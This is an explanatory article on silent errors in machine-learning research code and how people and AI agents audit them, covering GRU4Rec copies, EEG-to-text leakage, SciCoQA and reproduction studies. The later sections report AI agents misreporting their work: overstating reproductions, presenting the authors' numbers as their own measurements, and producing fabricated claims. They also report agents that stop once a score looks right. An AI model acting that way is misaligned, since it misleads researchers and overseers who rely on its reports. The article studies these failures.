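The version called GRU4REC-pytorch applied a function named softmax twice. Softmax turns a list of scores s into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If three products have scores of 5, 0 and 0, softmax gives the first a probability of 98.7%. Applying softmax again to the three probabilities lowers this to 57%, because the inputs now differ by less than 1. With 100 products, applying softmax twice can never give the right one more than 2.7%. The probabilities used in training therefore stay far from certainty, whatever the model has learned.

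The same code also applied softmax and sampling in the wrong order. To save time, GRU4Rec compares the right product with a small sample of wrong ones, and softmax should run only on those products. The copy ran softmax over the whole catalogue and sampled afterwards. In a shop with 40,000 products, each starts with a probability of about 1/40,000, and the signal that should raise the right product's score is weaker by about the same factor. The optimiser can make up for part of this, but Hidasi and Czapp found that training converged slowly.

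Another bug concerned the hidden state. GRU4Rec processes many shopping sessions in parallel. When one ends, another takes its slot, and the code has to reset that slot's hidden state so that the new session doesn't inherit the old one's clicks. GRU4REC-pytorch and another re-implementation, KerasGRU4Rec, kept a list of slots to reset but updated it only when some session ended. Until then, they reset the same slots after every click, so the network treated each click there as the start of a new session. GRU4REC-pytorch's test code had the opposite fault and did not properly reset the hidden state when a session ended.

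In GRU4Rec_Tensorflow, the trouble was partly a matter of vocabulary. Dropout sets a random share of the numbers inside a network to zero during training, which discourages memorisation. The official setting is the share to drop, and the copy read it as the share to keep. A user who asked for 10% dropout got 90%. At 50% the two readings agree, so a test at that value would have passed. (Hidasi and Czapp corrected this before their first measurement, so the losses below don't include it.)

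The same copy also started its optimiser, Adagrad, from an unsuitable value. For each weight, Adagrad keeps a running total G of the squared gradients and makes changes of this size:

change = learning rate × g / √G

G, the running sum of squared gradients, should start near zero. If it starts at 0.1 and the gradient stays at 0.01, the first update is about 32 times too small and the tenth about 10 times too small. After thousands of updates, the starting value hardly matters. This may explain why the re-implementation lost 43% of the official version's recall on Yoochoose, which has 29 million training clicks, but 87% to 94% on the three smallest datasets. The effect of BERT's missing bias correction also faded with long training, though that error made the early steps too large.

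KerasGRU4Rec had few outright bugs, but its programmer had hard-coded the layer size, the dropout and the learning rate. A researcher who found the best layer size for a dataset had no way to use it.

### Bugs and missing features

The table gives the range of drops in recall at 20 across the five datasets, as percentages of the full official version's recall. Recall at 20 is the share of tests in which the next product was among the 20 recommendations. All figures are for cross-entropy, the only loss function that every copy offered.

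| Copy | Official code with the same features missing | Copy out of the box | Copy after all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU4REC-pytorch | 30–42% | 79–91% | 37–62% |
| GRU4Rec_Tensorflow | 32–44% | 43–94% | 32–49% |
| Recpack | 1–14% | 9–51% | 6–42% |
| KerasGRU4Rec | 1–14% | 6–36% | 1–21% |
| Torch-GRU4Rec | 2–14% | 2–23% | No repairs beyond a typo |

On RetailRocket, one of the smaller datasets, the full official version has a recall of 0.495, which drops to 0.331 without the features that GRU4Rec_Tensorflow lacks. GRU4Rec_Tensorflow itself gets 0.044, and 0.339 after bug fixes. The bugs therefore lowered recall more than the missing features did, and fixing them recovered as much as was possible without adding features.

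The official version can use the same embedding for a product when it processes a click and when it scores a recommendation. None of the five re-implementations could do this, which is the main reason Torch-GRU4Rec, the most faithful of them, performed worse than the official version.

The worst result was a fall of 99.63% in GRU4REC-pytorch with the BPR-max loss function. With the same loss function on the Diginetica dataset, its recall was 0.007. Repairing only the prediction code raised this to 0.237, so most of the model's apparent failure came from errors in how it was tested.

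These measurements have two weaknesses. Hidasi is one of GRU4Rec's inventors and so has an interest in showing that the official version is better than GRU4Rec's reputation. The settings also came from tuning the official version, and a re-implementation that behaved differently might have done better with settings of its own. But separate tuning could not have restored a missing feature, and anyone can check the bugs in the public code.

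### A faulty copy as a baseline

Suppose a team's new recommender has a recall of 0.40 on Diginetica. The official GRU4Rec reaches 0.487, so the new method is worse. The five re-implementations, used unmodified, reach 0.425, 0.392, 0.328, 0.046 and 0.028. With four of the five as the baseline, the team would report that its method beats GRU4Rec, and with the worst one, its recall would be about 14 times the baseline's.

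A faulty copy that deflates a baseline's score gives the same advantage to every new method compared with it. Because the copy gives about the same low score each time, the papers seem to confirm one another. According to Hidasi and Czapp, most papers don't mention which implementation of a baseline they used, and published results for GRU4Rec are inconsistent. They suspect that faulty copies have falsified the results of many projects, but nobody can say how many without knowing which implementations were used.

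Hidasi and Czapp advise researchers to use the official implementation or check a copy against it, and to name the code they used. Checking a copy of GRU4Rec is easier than testing a new model, which has no known output to compare with, because the official code can run on the same data with the same settings. For this reason, they were surprised by how poor the copies were. They have since released their own PyTorch and TensorFlow versions, which they validated against the original. They leave open who should correct older papers and whether an abandoned copy should stay online.

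### The dispute over influence maximisation

People who check other people's code can make the same mistakes. Influence maximisation algorithms choose a fixed number of people in a social network, called seeds, so that a message starting with them reaches as many others as possible. *Debunking the Myths of Influence Maximization* (Arora, Galhotra and Ranu, 2017) compared 11 of these algorithms under the same conditions and disputed several published claims.

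One claim was that the SimPath algorithm was faster than the older LDAG. Arora and colleagues reported that SimPath had not finished after 2,400 hours (100 days) on networks of YouTube users and of researchers in DBLP, a publication database.

Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *Refutations on "Debunking the Myths of Influence Maximization"*, found that SimPath was stuck in an endless loop. SimPath explores paths through a network and backtracks when it has followed one far enough. The code used 0 as a marker during backtracking and assumed that no person in the network had that number. In the two files that Arora and colleagues supplied, one person was numbered 0, and the program could not distinguish that person from the marker. With the people renumbered from 1, SimPath chose 200 seeds in 8.6 minutes on DBLP and in 667 minutes on YouTube, where LDAG needed 5,047 minutes.

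This error was also silent, because the program never crashed and "did not finish" is a plausible entry in a table of running times. Arora and colleagues had a clue in their own results, since SimPath finished in 34.6 minutes on a larger DBLP network that they had obtained from SimPath's inventors. The two networks used different rules for how people influence each other, but that hardly explains a gap between half an hour and 100 days.

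The correction does not show that SimPath is always faster than LDAG. Arora and colleagues had also found LDAG faster at 200 seeds on two small networks where SimPath did finish. LDAG took 0.37 minutes to SimPath's 1.5 on one network, and 1.5 minutes to 8.1 on the other. Lu and colleagues did not rerun those tests, and in their own DBLP test LDAG caught up with SimPath after about 130 seeds.

Lu and colleagues also objected to how the benchmark compared speeds. Many of these algorithms have a setting that trades quality for time. To measure how long each algorithm takes to get close to its own best result, Arora and colleagues found the largest average number of people it could reach, subtracted one standard deviation, and used the fastest setting that still met this target. Lu and colleagues replied that this sets a higher target for a better algorithm. In their invented example, algorithm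 A can reach 1,600 people and B only 600, with a standard deviation of 200 for both. A must reach 1,400, which takes more than two hours, while B must reach only 400, which takes a second. B would rank as faster in the benchmark, even if A could reach 400 people sooner. This objection seems right for anyone choosing which algorithm to use.

Lu and colleagues measured the standard deviations at two universities and got values about ten times larger than those Arora and colleagues had published. Arora and colleagues told them by email that they had removed outliers by "binning" and "smoothing", which their paper didn't mention. Averaging the simulations in groups of 100 would shrink a standard deviation by a factor of ten, though it isn't clear that they did this. A smaller standard deviation raises the target, which forces algorithms to use slower settings. According to Lu and colleagues,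 the IMM algorithm could have run 37 times faster on one network with the larger value.

Both sides had a stake in the results. Lu and colleagues, who wrote the refutation, include inventors of SimPath and IMM. Arora and Galhotra had helped invent EaSyIM, which the benchmark paper recommends when memory is scarce, although in the paper's own tests EaSyIM failed to finish within 40 hours on most of the largest networks. The 11 claims that Lu and colleagues dispute do not include the finding on CELF++. Its inventors had said it was 35% faster than its predecessor, CELF, but Arora and colleagues found almost no difference over 12 runs.

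Arora, Galhotra and Ranu conceded on the project's web page, *Influence Maximization (IM) on Social Networks*, that the SimPath times for DBLP and YouTube were wrong. They blamed an undocumented assumption in the released code and promised corrected times. Their complaint about the code is fair, but it does not explain why nobody investigated during the 100 days. They conceded nothing on the wider criticism, and pointed out that the programme committee of SIGMOD, the database conference that had accepted the paper, discussed it again after receiving the complaints and kept it.

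They added that neutral third parties had evaluated their experiments and marked the paper "SIGMOD Reproducible". This doesn't answer the question Lu and colleagues raised, because anybody who reran SimPath on the same two files would have hit the same endless loop.

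## How is research code audited, and how well can AI models do it?

A code auditor checks the released code and data for particular errors, such as SimPath's endless loop, with or without rerunning the experiments. The most thorough way is to compare the code with a trusted version, as Hidasi and Czapp did for GRU4Rec, but tests that take much less work would have exposed many of the other errors described so far. In each test, the auditor changes one thing and compares the new score with the score that a sound experiment would give.

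### Seven cheap tests

The first four tests in the table need no retraining, so an auditor would normally start with them.

| Test | Result if the experiment is sound | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Run a trivial baseline through the same scoring code | The new method wins clearly | Badly tuned baselines, test sets that reward guessing or memorising |
| Search for test items that are also in the training data | No matches, or a share that the paper reports | Cross-split duplicates, the wrong file loaded as the test set |
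| Set the test batch size to one | Same score | A discarded last batch, predictions that mix examples |
| Compute the metric on toy cases, with the official implementation alongside | Same values | Lenient tie-breaking, faulty metric packages, right answers counted as wrong |
| Replace the inputs with noise and retrain | The score falls to that of a blind guess | Answers that reach the model by some other route |
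| Shuffle the labels and rerun the whole pipeline | The score falls to chance | Leakage that the pipeline creates, lenient scoring |
| List every constant and vary each one | Little change, or a change the paper explains | Undocumented constants, unsuitable defaults |

An auditor can check scoring code with toy cases that take minutes to write, such as a perfect set of answers, a set in which every candidate gets the same score, and a few short examples worked out by hand. Cases like these would have exposed the scoring faults in the knowledge-graph studies and in PCQM-Contact.

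Shuffling the training labels would have exposed the gzip team's rule for ties, which counted a prediction as correct if either of the two nearest neighbours had the correct label. In a dataset with ten equally common classes, shuffling would make the neighbours' labels random, and a correctly scored classifier would be right 10% of the time. The team's code would have reported 19%, because at least one neighbour has the correct label with probability 1 − 0.9².

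The test can expose an oversampling error only if the labels are shuffled before the oversampling. Vandewiele and colleagues in effect ran it this way with their randomly labelled points, and it exposed the error. If they had shuffled the labels afterwards, the near-copies would have had unrelated labels and the test would have missed the leak. The test also misses copies that were already in the raw data. Twenty photographs of one stop sign would get twenty separate random labels, so memorising one wouldn't help with the others. The search for overlap has to catch those copies, including edited ones.

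Varying the constants is the test that takes the most compute. Twenty constants with two alternative values each need 40 extra runs, so it makes sense to start with the ones the paper doesn't mention. A check that finds no problem can also become outdated, as METR's 2025 check of its penalty did.

When a paper credits its architecture for its results, an auditor can also use the permutation test that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues ran on ConvNCF. None of these tests reliably reveals a setting tuned on the test set.

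### Brain signals and noise

The noise test undermined a line of research on turning brain signals into text. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. It avoids the surgery that implanted electrodes require, and researchers hope to use it to help people who cannot speak or move. In a widely copied design from 2022, one network processes the EEG of a person reading a sentence, and a pretrained language model, BART, then generates text meant to match the sentence.

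BART writes one token at a time and bases each choice partly on the tokens before it. Training such a model normally involves teacher forcing, which speeds up learning by giving the model the true preceding tokens instead of its own guesses. The published evaluations also used teacher forcing during scoring. When the model had to produce the seventh word of a film review, it already had the correct first six, however well it had decoded the brain signals. This is leakage, because nobody will have those words when a patient is trying to say something.

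Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, tested the design on ZuCo, a collection of EEG recordings from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. They split the data so that no test sentence was in the training set. They trained and tested the model on every combination of real EEG and random numbers, with and without teacher forcing. The table shows BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of the output's words that also occur in the true sentence.

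| Trained on | Tested on | With teacher forcing | Without teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 |

One test sentence was a reviewer's verdict that a film was neither particularly good nor monstrous. With teacher forcing, the model's output was "'s a a bad good movie, but it is it bad bad. one." This is gibberish, but it has several of the right words in the right order. The model that had only received noise produced exactly the same string. Without teacher forcing, the model that received real EEG wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946."

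Teacher forcing multiplied BLEU-1 by between 2.6 and 4.5, depending on the language model and the data selected. The noise rows show that the score of 13.7 that remained without it is not evidence of a real signal, which Jo and colleagues could not have established by only switching off teacher forcing. A language model that writes plausible English will match some words of almost any sentence.

Training on noise as well as testing on it was important because it shows what the language model can do with no information from the brain. Testing an EEG-trained model on noise is quicker, but a lower score could mean only that the model had never seen noise before.

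One result slightly favours EEG: without teacher forcing, a different language model, T5, scored 16.6 on EEG and 15.5 on noise. Jo and colleagues report only one score for each set-up, so the one-point difference could be chance.

### How EEG researchers responded

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the noise test on eight models, including three designed for EEG-to-text. On ZuCo, none of the scores on real EEG was statistically distinguishable from the score on noise. They also note that the paper on DeWave, one of these models, had disclosed that its evaluation used teacher forcing to stop early mistakes from accumulating.

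They blame the dataset, ZuCo. A person's EEG changes from day to day with attention, tiredness and exact electrode position, and ZuCo has no repeated readings of the same sentence by the same person in different sessions. A model therefore has little chance to learn which part of the signal belongs to the sentence. For their own dataset, COFETT, participants read sentences word by word and then silently recalled them over eight days, repeating one set of sentences four times and another 16 times.

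Zhang and colleagues also changed how models are scored. The model now turns the EEG into a list of numbers instead of writing text, and its score is the correlation between that list and the one a language model gives for the true sentence. On COFETT, the eight models scored between 9% and 17% with real EEG and between 1% and 7% with noise, so models seem to score higher on this benchmark by using the brain signals.

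The noise scores need checking, though. For all eight models, the published noise score on COFETT is the same, to two decimal places, as the noise score on ZuCo without teacher forcing. Separate training runs on different sentences would be very unlikely to produce this match. Somebody may have copied the ZuCo scores into the COFETT results, in which case the new benchmark lacks the control that supports it.

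The repeated sentences may also cause leakage. Zhang and colleagues took the training and test data from different sessions, but if a sentence occurs in both, the model may only have to recognise it. That would still be evidence that EEG carries some information about language, but it's a much easier task than writing down a new thought. When they compared recordings, they found that the imagined sentence had only a small effect after accounting for the person and the day.

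### SciCoQA: asking a model to compare the paper with the code

An auditor has to read the code to find where it differs from the paper, and language models can do some of that reading. Baumgärtner and Gurevych built SciCoQA to measure how many of these discrepancies models find. The dataset contains 635, of which 92 are real and 543 synthetic.

The 92 real examples come from 72 papers. Baumgärtner and Gurevych found 42 of them in complaints on GitHub, starting from 10,636 posts about 1,890 projects, and the other 50 in 171 reports by people who had tried to reproduce a paper. Models narrowed down the candidates, people checked them by hand, and two models then checked each remaining one against the paper and the code. GPT-5 created the synthetic examples by changing the code of 204 papers, about half of them from outside computer science.

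SciCoQA excludes ordinary bugs and settings that a user can easily change, and sorts the rest into three types. In a difference, the code does something other than what the paper describes. In a code omission, the paper describes a step that the code lacks. In a paper omission, the code contains an important step that the paper never mentions. Differences make up 55% of the real cases.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models each paper with its code and asked them to list the discrepancies between the two. Another model judged whether each list included the known discrepancy. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini did best, each finding 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7%). GPT-5 found 70% of the synthetic discrepancies, but it had written them itself.

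Paper omissions were the hardest type to find and code omissions the easiest. To find a code omission, a model can take a detail from the paper, such as PPO's clipping formula, and search the code for it. To find a paper omission, such as a limit on rewards that the PPO paper left out or barely mentioned, the model has to start from the code. The code also creates folders, sets the number of processor threads and adds tiny constants to avoid dividing by zero, none of which a paper should mention. The model has to decide which of hundreds of unmentioned details matter.

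The models also did worse on longer inputs, and most did worst on the newest papers, which they were least likely to have seen in training. Without the paper, the leading models still scored about half as high on the real discrepancies. They may have relied on summaries in the project files or on what they had retained of the paper from training.

Most of the discrepancies that the models reported were real. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked 224 reported discrepancies, from 20 papers, that were not already known. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 94% of its cases, GPT-5 in 86% and the small open model GPT-OSS 20B in 67%. Adding the confirmed discrepancies to the known ones brought the total for the 20 papers to 129, and each of the three models had found between 41% and 56% of them. If one of these models reported no discrepancies, that was therefore weak evidence that the code matched the paper.

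### Dude: searching in both directions

*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a system designed to find details that papers omit. Some of its agents (models that work through a task in steps, using tools) check whether the paper's claims appear in the code, and others check whether notable steps in the code appear in the paper.

Both searches cause false alarms. A paper may say only that the team "normalised" its data, which could mean several methods. If an agent assumes one method and the code uses another, it will report a discrepancy. In Dude, an agent that knows the paper therefore reviews each reported discrepancy and supplies more exact wording. A second agent then checks the code again. This process runs for up to two rounds.

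Agents also tend to report trivial details. Dude filters these first by general guidance on what matters in a research project, then by relevance to the particular paper. For example, storing a model's weights as 8-bit integers is essential information in a paper on shrinking models but a side issue in a paper on a new kind of attention.

The table shows results on the 92 real discrepancies in SciCoQA, all with GPT-5.4. The counts follow from the published percentages.

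| Method | Discrepancies found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 54 | 5 |
| One agent, told to search in both directions | 59 | 11 |
| Several agents, both directions, no safeguards | 69 | 24 |
| Dude without the review of accusations | 69 | 10 |
| Dude without the filter | 75 | 26 |
| Dude | 74 | 5 |

Dude found 80% of the discrepancies with no more false alarms than a single agent. Its gain over the single agent was largest for paper omissions, averaging 28.5 percentage points across four models. The filter accounted for most of the reduction in false alarms, but it also removed one real discrepancy. Dude used only 7% more text than the single agent.

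The scoring ignores valid discrepancies that SciCoQA doesn't list. Liu and colleagues also seem to have tried different numbers of review rounds on the same 92 cases, so some of the gain may come from tuning. Tuning is less likely to have affected a test on 20 papers from recent conferences. In that test, Dude reported 45 valid discrepancies and 3 invalid ones, a single agent reported 29 and 3, and the version without safeguards reported 46 and 21. Nobody knows how many discrepancies those 20 papers contain in total.

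### False alarms on scientific code

Other audits have produced many more false alarms. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested a system in which one company's model checks the work of another's. In one study, the auditor read short scientific programs eight times each, without seeing the tests that decided whether they were correct. A program counted as flagged if any reading found a serious fault.

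The auditor flagged 88% of the faulty programs and 69% of the correct ones. Each program implemented one step of a larger problem, and the auditor sometimes objected that a program didn't solve the whole problem. When Dong rewrote the instructions to focus on the single step, the auditor flagged 73% of the faulty programs and 36% of the correct ones.

An auditor with those rates is hard to use in practice. If 10 of 100 programs were faulty, it would flag about 7 of them and about 32 of the 90 correct ones, so fewer than one in five flagged programs would be faulty. Some of the programs labeled faulty may also be correct, because independent experts have found contradictory instructions and wrong reference answers in the benchmark that supplied them.

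On ordinary programming exercises, one reading caught 11% of faulty solutions that had already passed the visible tests. Eight readings caught 30% but also flagged 16% of correct solutions.

A bug report may not be much more reliable because a second agent agrees with it. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that coding agents find with 2,457 bugs that maintainers later fixed in 20 software projects, and found that the agents agreed with one another but not with the maintainers. Some of the bugs that only the agents reported may be real but not yet fixed.

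### Repairing planted bugs

An agent that can run the code has more evidence to work with than one that only reads it. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in 22 machine-learning projects and asked 14 models to find and repair them. A repair counted only if the score recovered and every bug was gone.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best on projects with one bug each, repairing 95% of them. When projects were twice the size and had 23 to 60 bugs each, the best rate was 9% (2 of 22). On projects with ten bugs each, Opus 5.5 restored the score to 92% of its original value on average but fully repaired only 14% of the projects. This suggests that an agent that stops when the score looks right can leave bugs unfixed.

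All the models were worse at fixing bugs that left the validation score intact and damaged only the test predictions. In one case, the output labels were off by one position, and the test score fell to 0.017 while the validation score stayed at 0.953. The most realistic bugs were also the hardest. They were typically poor modelling choices, such as discarding too many negative examples, written in valid code that doesn't look wrong to a reader.

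The planted bugs differ from many of the errors in published research. Each set had to crash the program or lower its score, so the test largely excluded leakage, which raises scores. The agents also knew from the start that something was broken, whereas a researcher with a pleasing result has no such warning and no crash or low score to investigate.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Models can also audit the benchmarks themselves. SWE-Bench Pro gives a model a description of a feature to add to existing software, and hidden tests check whether the model's code works. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro after dropping an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explained that it dropped the older benchmark partly because models that had seen the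 problems in training were more likely to pass.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the replacement. An automated filter read the descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In one, agents inspected the software, ran the tests and studied how models had failed, several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis.

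The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. The engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises this as about 30%, and found four main faults:

- Some tests are too strict and reject working solutions because they demand details that the description never mentions.
- Some descriptions leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably guess.
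- Some tests cover too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions pass.
- Some descriptions are misleading and point to the wrong behaviour.

The engineers' judgments matched the agents' fault categories in 74% of cases. They disagreed most about tests that cover too little, which engineers chose as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. Low test coverage is the only one of the four faults that clearly raises scores, so the agents may have been better at noticing unfair failures than undeserved passes.

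The pass rate implies that undeserved or lucky passes are common. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes only the sound tasks, and all of them, scores 72.6%, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 28% of the broken ones. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, that minimum is 42%. Such passes could come from weak tests, good guesses or having seen the solution in training.

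OpenAI sells models that it tests on such benchmarks, so it isn't a neutral judge, but an outsider reached a similar conclusion. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a check of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable because the description was ambiguous or the tests were too narrow. That figure leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass. OpenAI's engineers looked only at the 286 tasks the filter had flagged, so the true share of broken tasks could also be higher than 30%.

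### Agents as reproducers

An agent can also try to reproduce a paper's result. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had to reproduce one preselected result from each paper within a set tolerance. A separate model then traced the agent's number back to the run that produced it.

| What the paper's authors had released | Best agent's success rate |
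|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| Data only | 15% |

The agents did not run out of computing time in their failed attempts, which used 29% of their allowance on average. Salunkhe and colleagues left out agents built on Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the strongest agents of late 2026 would probably do better than those tested.

In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but did not reproduce the published number. The cause could be a mistake by the agent, random variation or an error in the paper, and nobody repeated the experiments by hand to find out. The successful runs are weak evidence about silent errors, because 58 of the 73 used the authors' own code and would have repeated any fault in it.

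Hugging Face and the website AlphaXiv tried the same thing on a much larger scale in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* asked volunteers to use their coding agents to try to reproduce papers from ICML, another leading conference, and to publish a log of each attempt. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people took part in 19 days and produced 6,816 logs on 2,226 papers. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and all the tested claims in 266 of them. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was refuted or disputed.

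Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single failed attempt by an agent is weak evidence against a paper. Many attempts also lacked the original materials or tested a claim on a smaller scale. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organisers told the judge not to trust the agents' verdicts and rechecked every claimed refutation.

Better record-keeping seems to help. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, made an agent list a paper's claims as targets and record evidence for each. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a summary of the study, reports that an agent could finish only when the evidence was in place, and that 12 runs on four papers matched all 158 targets. This score isn't comparable with the 41% above because the agents drew up the targets themselves, and different runs divided the same paper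 differently.

### Errors that agents add

Agents also add new errors to research code. The most common mistake that Salunkhe and colleagues found, in 63 of the 400 runs, was writing a method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In 38 runs, the agent measured the wrong released file, for example the wrong version of a model. Stronger agents did not make this mistake less often. For seven papers, the released files themselves contained a setting that differed from the one in the paper. In nine runs, the agent reported a number from the authors' files as if it had measured it.

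The agents both overstated and understated their successes. They reported 128, of which the auditing model confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 and was credited with 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 and was credited with 27. In successful runs, agents that had to rebuild part of a method tended to check it against a figure in the paper before spending computing time on it.

AI systems that carry out whole research projects make the same kinds of errors in their own papers. MLReplicate, a study cited by Salunkhe and colleagues, examined 45 manuscripts from six such systems. An automated reviewer accepted ten of them, and human reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews of those ten.

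Dong used invented reports to test ways of catching such errors. In 49 reports, a number disagreed with the results file or the log of the run. In another 25, the result was wrong but the report, results file and log all agreed. An ordinary program that traces every number to its source caught all 49 in the first group and none in the second. The AI auditor flagged 23 of the 25 and gave a sound reason for 21.

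The two kinds of check also complemented each other on datasets with planted faults. A program based on the documentation caught 92 of 140, the model caught 65, and together they caught 112. The model also reported defects in some of the supposedly clean items in these studies. Dong read these reports and found that some were correct, because Dong had introduced defects while preparing the items.

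## How common are these errors, and what happens after one is found?

Nobody knows what share of published machine-learning results contain a silent error. The ICML exercise that Abid describes covered many papers, but when an agent's attempt fails, the agent is often at fault. Other researchers have counted leakage, misused datasets, complaints about released code and mistakes in the text of papers.

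### Leakage in 30 scientific fields

The best-known count comes from Kapoor and Narayanan, who collect reviews in which researchers checked machine-learning papers in their own field. Their 2023 paper, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, reported leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, their online list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields, covering 648 affected papers. Vandewiele and colleagues' study of premature birth accounts for 21 of those papers.

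For 20 of the 41 reviews, the list also gives the number of papers examined. Together those reviews covered 1,014 papers and found problems in 560, or 55%. The share ranges from 15% in a review of neuroimaging to 100% in reviews of family relations and satellite imaging. One review of attempts to predict court decisions found problems in 156 of 171 papers. Without that review, the overall share falls to 48%.

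Kapoor and Narayanan's list doesn't give an error rate for science in general, because a review that found nothing wrong would not be on it. In 14 of the reviews, the problems include having no train/test split, which a careful reader can often see without opening the code. The list also mostly leaves out research on new methods, such as the gzip and ConvNCF papers, because it covers scientists who use machine learning to answer questions in their own fields.

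### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan also did their own review, described in an early draft titled *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* (2021). They narrowed 124 recent papers on civil war to 15 that predicted wars and tested the predictions on separate data. Twelve of the 15 had released complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan read that code and found errors in four papers, the same four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method.

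All four errors were leakage, and none was visible in the text of the papers. In a paper by Muchlinski and colleagues, more than 95% of the values in the test data were missing. The code filled the gaps in the training and test data together, using a program whose inputs included whether a war had broken out. If poor countries had more wars in the training data, the program would tend to fill in a low income for a test country that had a war, and the model could then "predict" the war from the low income.

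Two other teams reused a training set whose missing values Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in, and split it into their own training and test data. The fourth paper's inputs included variables from other datasets that recorded civil wars, so its model was given the outcome it was supposed to predict.

Correcting the errors removed most or all of the complex models' advantage. In one paper, their lead in AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5, fell from 0.14 to 0.015. In the other three, the lead disappeared. On the dataset whose inputs had included the answer, no corrected model beat a forecast that each country would stay as it was the year before.

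If errors were equally likely in any of the 12 papers, the chance of four errors falling in exactly those four papers would be 1 in 495. That figure overstates the evidence, because two of the teams inherited their error from another team, and Kapoor and Narayanan knew what each paper claimed when they read its code. They also reran almost none of the papers whose code looked sound, so they may have missed errors there. Even so, one would expect this pattern if leakage had produced the claims.

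### A dataset that 139 papers misused

BigCloneBench is a collection of Java functions for testing programs that look for clones, pieces of code that resemble each other or do the same job. Its makers asked judges which functions contained, for example, code that copies a file. They then labelled every pair of such functions as clones, and nobody checked the pairs. The file-copying group includes a function of three lines and another of 762 lines, most of which do something else.

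BigCloneBench was built to test whether programs could find copied code, and it still works for that. Other teams later used it to train and test models that should recognise when two differently written functions do the same thing. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, checked 406 pairs that were labelled as clones but had little text in common. Such pairs make up 95% of the dataset's labelled clones. Only 27 of the 406 did the same thing, so 93% of the labels in the sample were wrong. The judgement is partly subjective, and the two researchers at first disagreed about 42 pairs, but a language model that labelled the same pairs agreed with their final verdict on 97%.

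They then examined 179 papers that had used the dataset and concluded that 139 (78%) had relied on those pairs in a way that threatens their results. They read the papers but did not rerun the systems, so they did not show that the results were wrong. The 78% applies only to papers that used this suspect dataset.

The effect on a score can be huge. One paper reported a precision (the share of reported clones that are real) of 99.8% and a recall (the share of real clones that the system found) of 88.3%. These combine into an F1 score of 93.7%. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul put the true values at 6.7%, 5.9% and 6.3%. Their precision follows from the sample, but their recall looks too low, because they count the wrongly labelled pairs as clones that the system missed. If the system flagged 88% of pairs whatever the functions did, it would also find about 88% of the real clones, and its F1 would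 be:

2 × 0.067 × 0.883 / (0.067 + 0.883) ≈ 0.12

A fall from 94% to 12% still leaves little of the original result. But the code in all 139 papers may be correct, because the error is in the answer key and in the decision to use it for this purpose.

### Bugs that stay in the repository

*Reproducibility and Geometric Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Hille, Stubbemann and Hanika, 2024) examines the code behind research on graph neural networks and gives a long list of questions to ask about a published experiment. Three concern known bugs: whether one was never fixed, whether someone posted a solution that the experiment's authors never applied, and whether they sent out a fix privately, for example by email, which leaves later readers unable to tell what changed.

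They started with 9,223 papers, kept the 100 with the most citations per year, and had 42 left after removing those without a new method or public code. They fully assessed six of them and found bugs only in GraphSAGE, the network whose accuracy Platonov and colleagues measured on duplicated nodes. Its script for scoring one dataset was incomplete, and the owners had not yet accepted a fix that someone had submitted.

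One in six is not a usable rate because the sample was small and selective. Hille and colleagues had already worked with three of the six papers, and they acknowledge that leaving out papers whose reproduction failed completely may have created a bias towards positive results.

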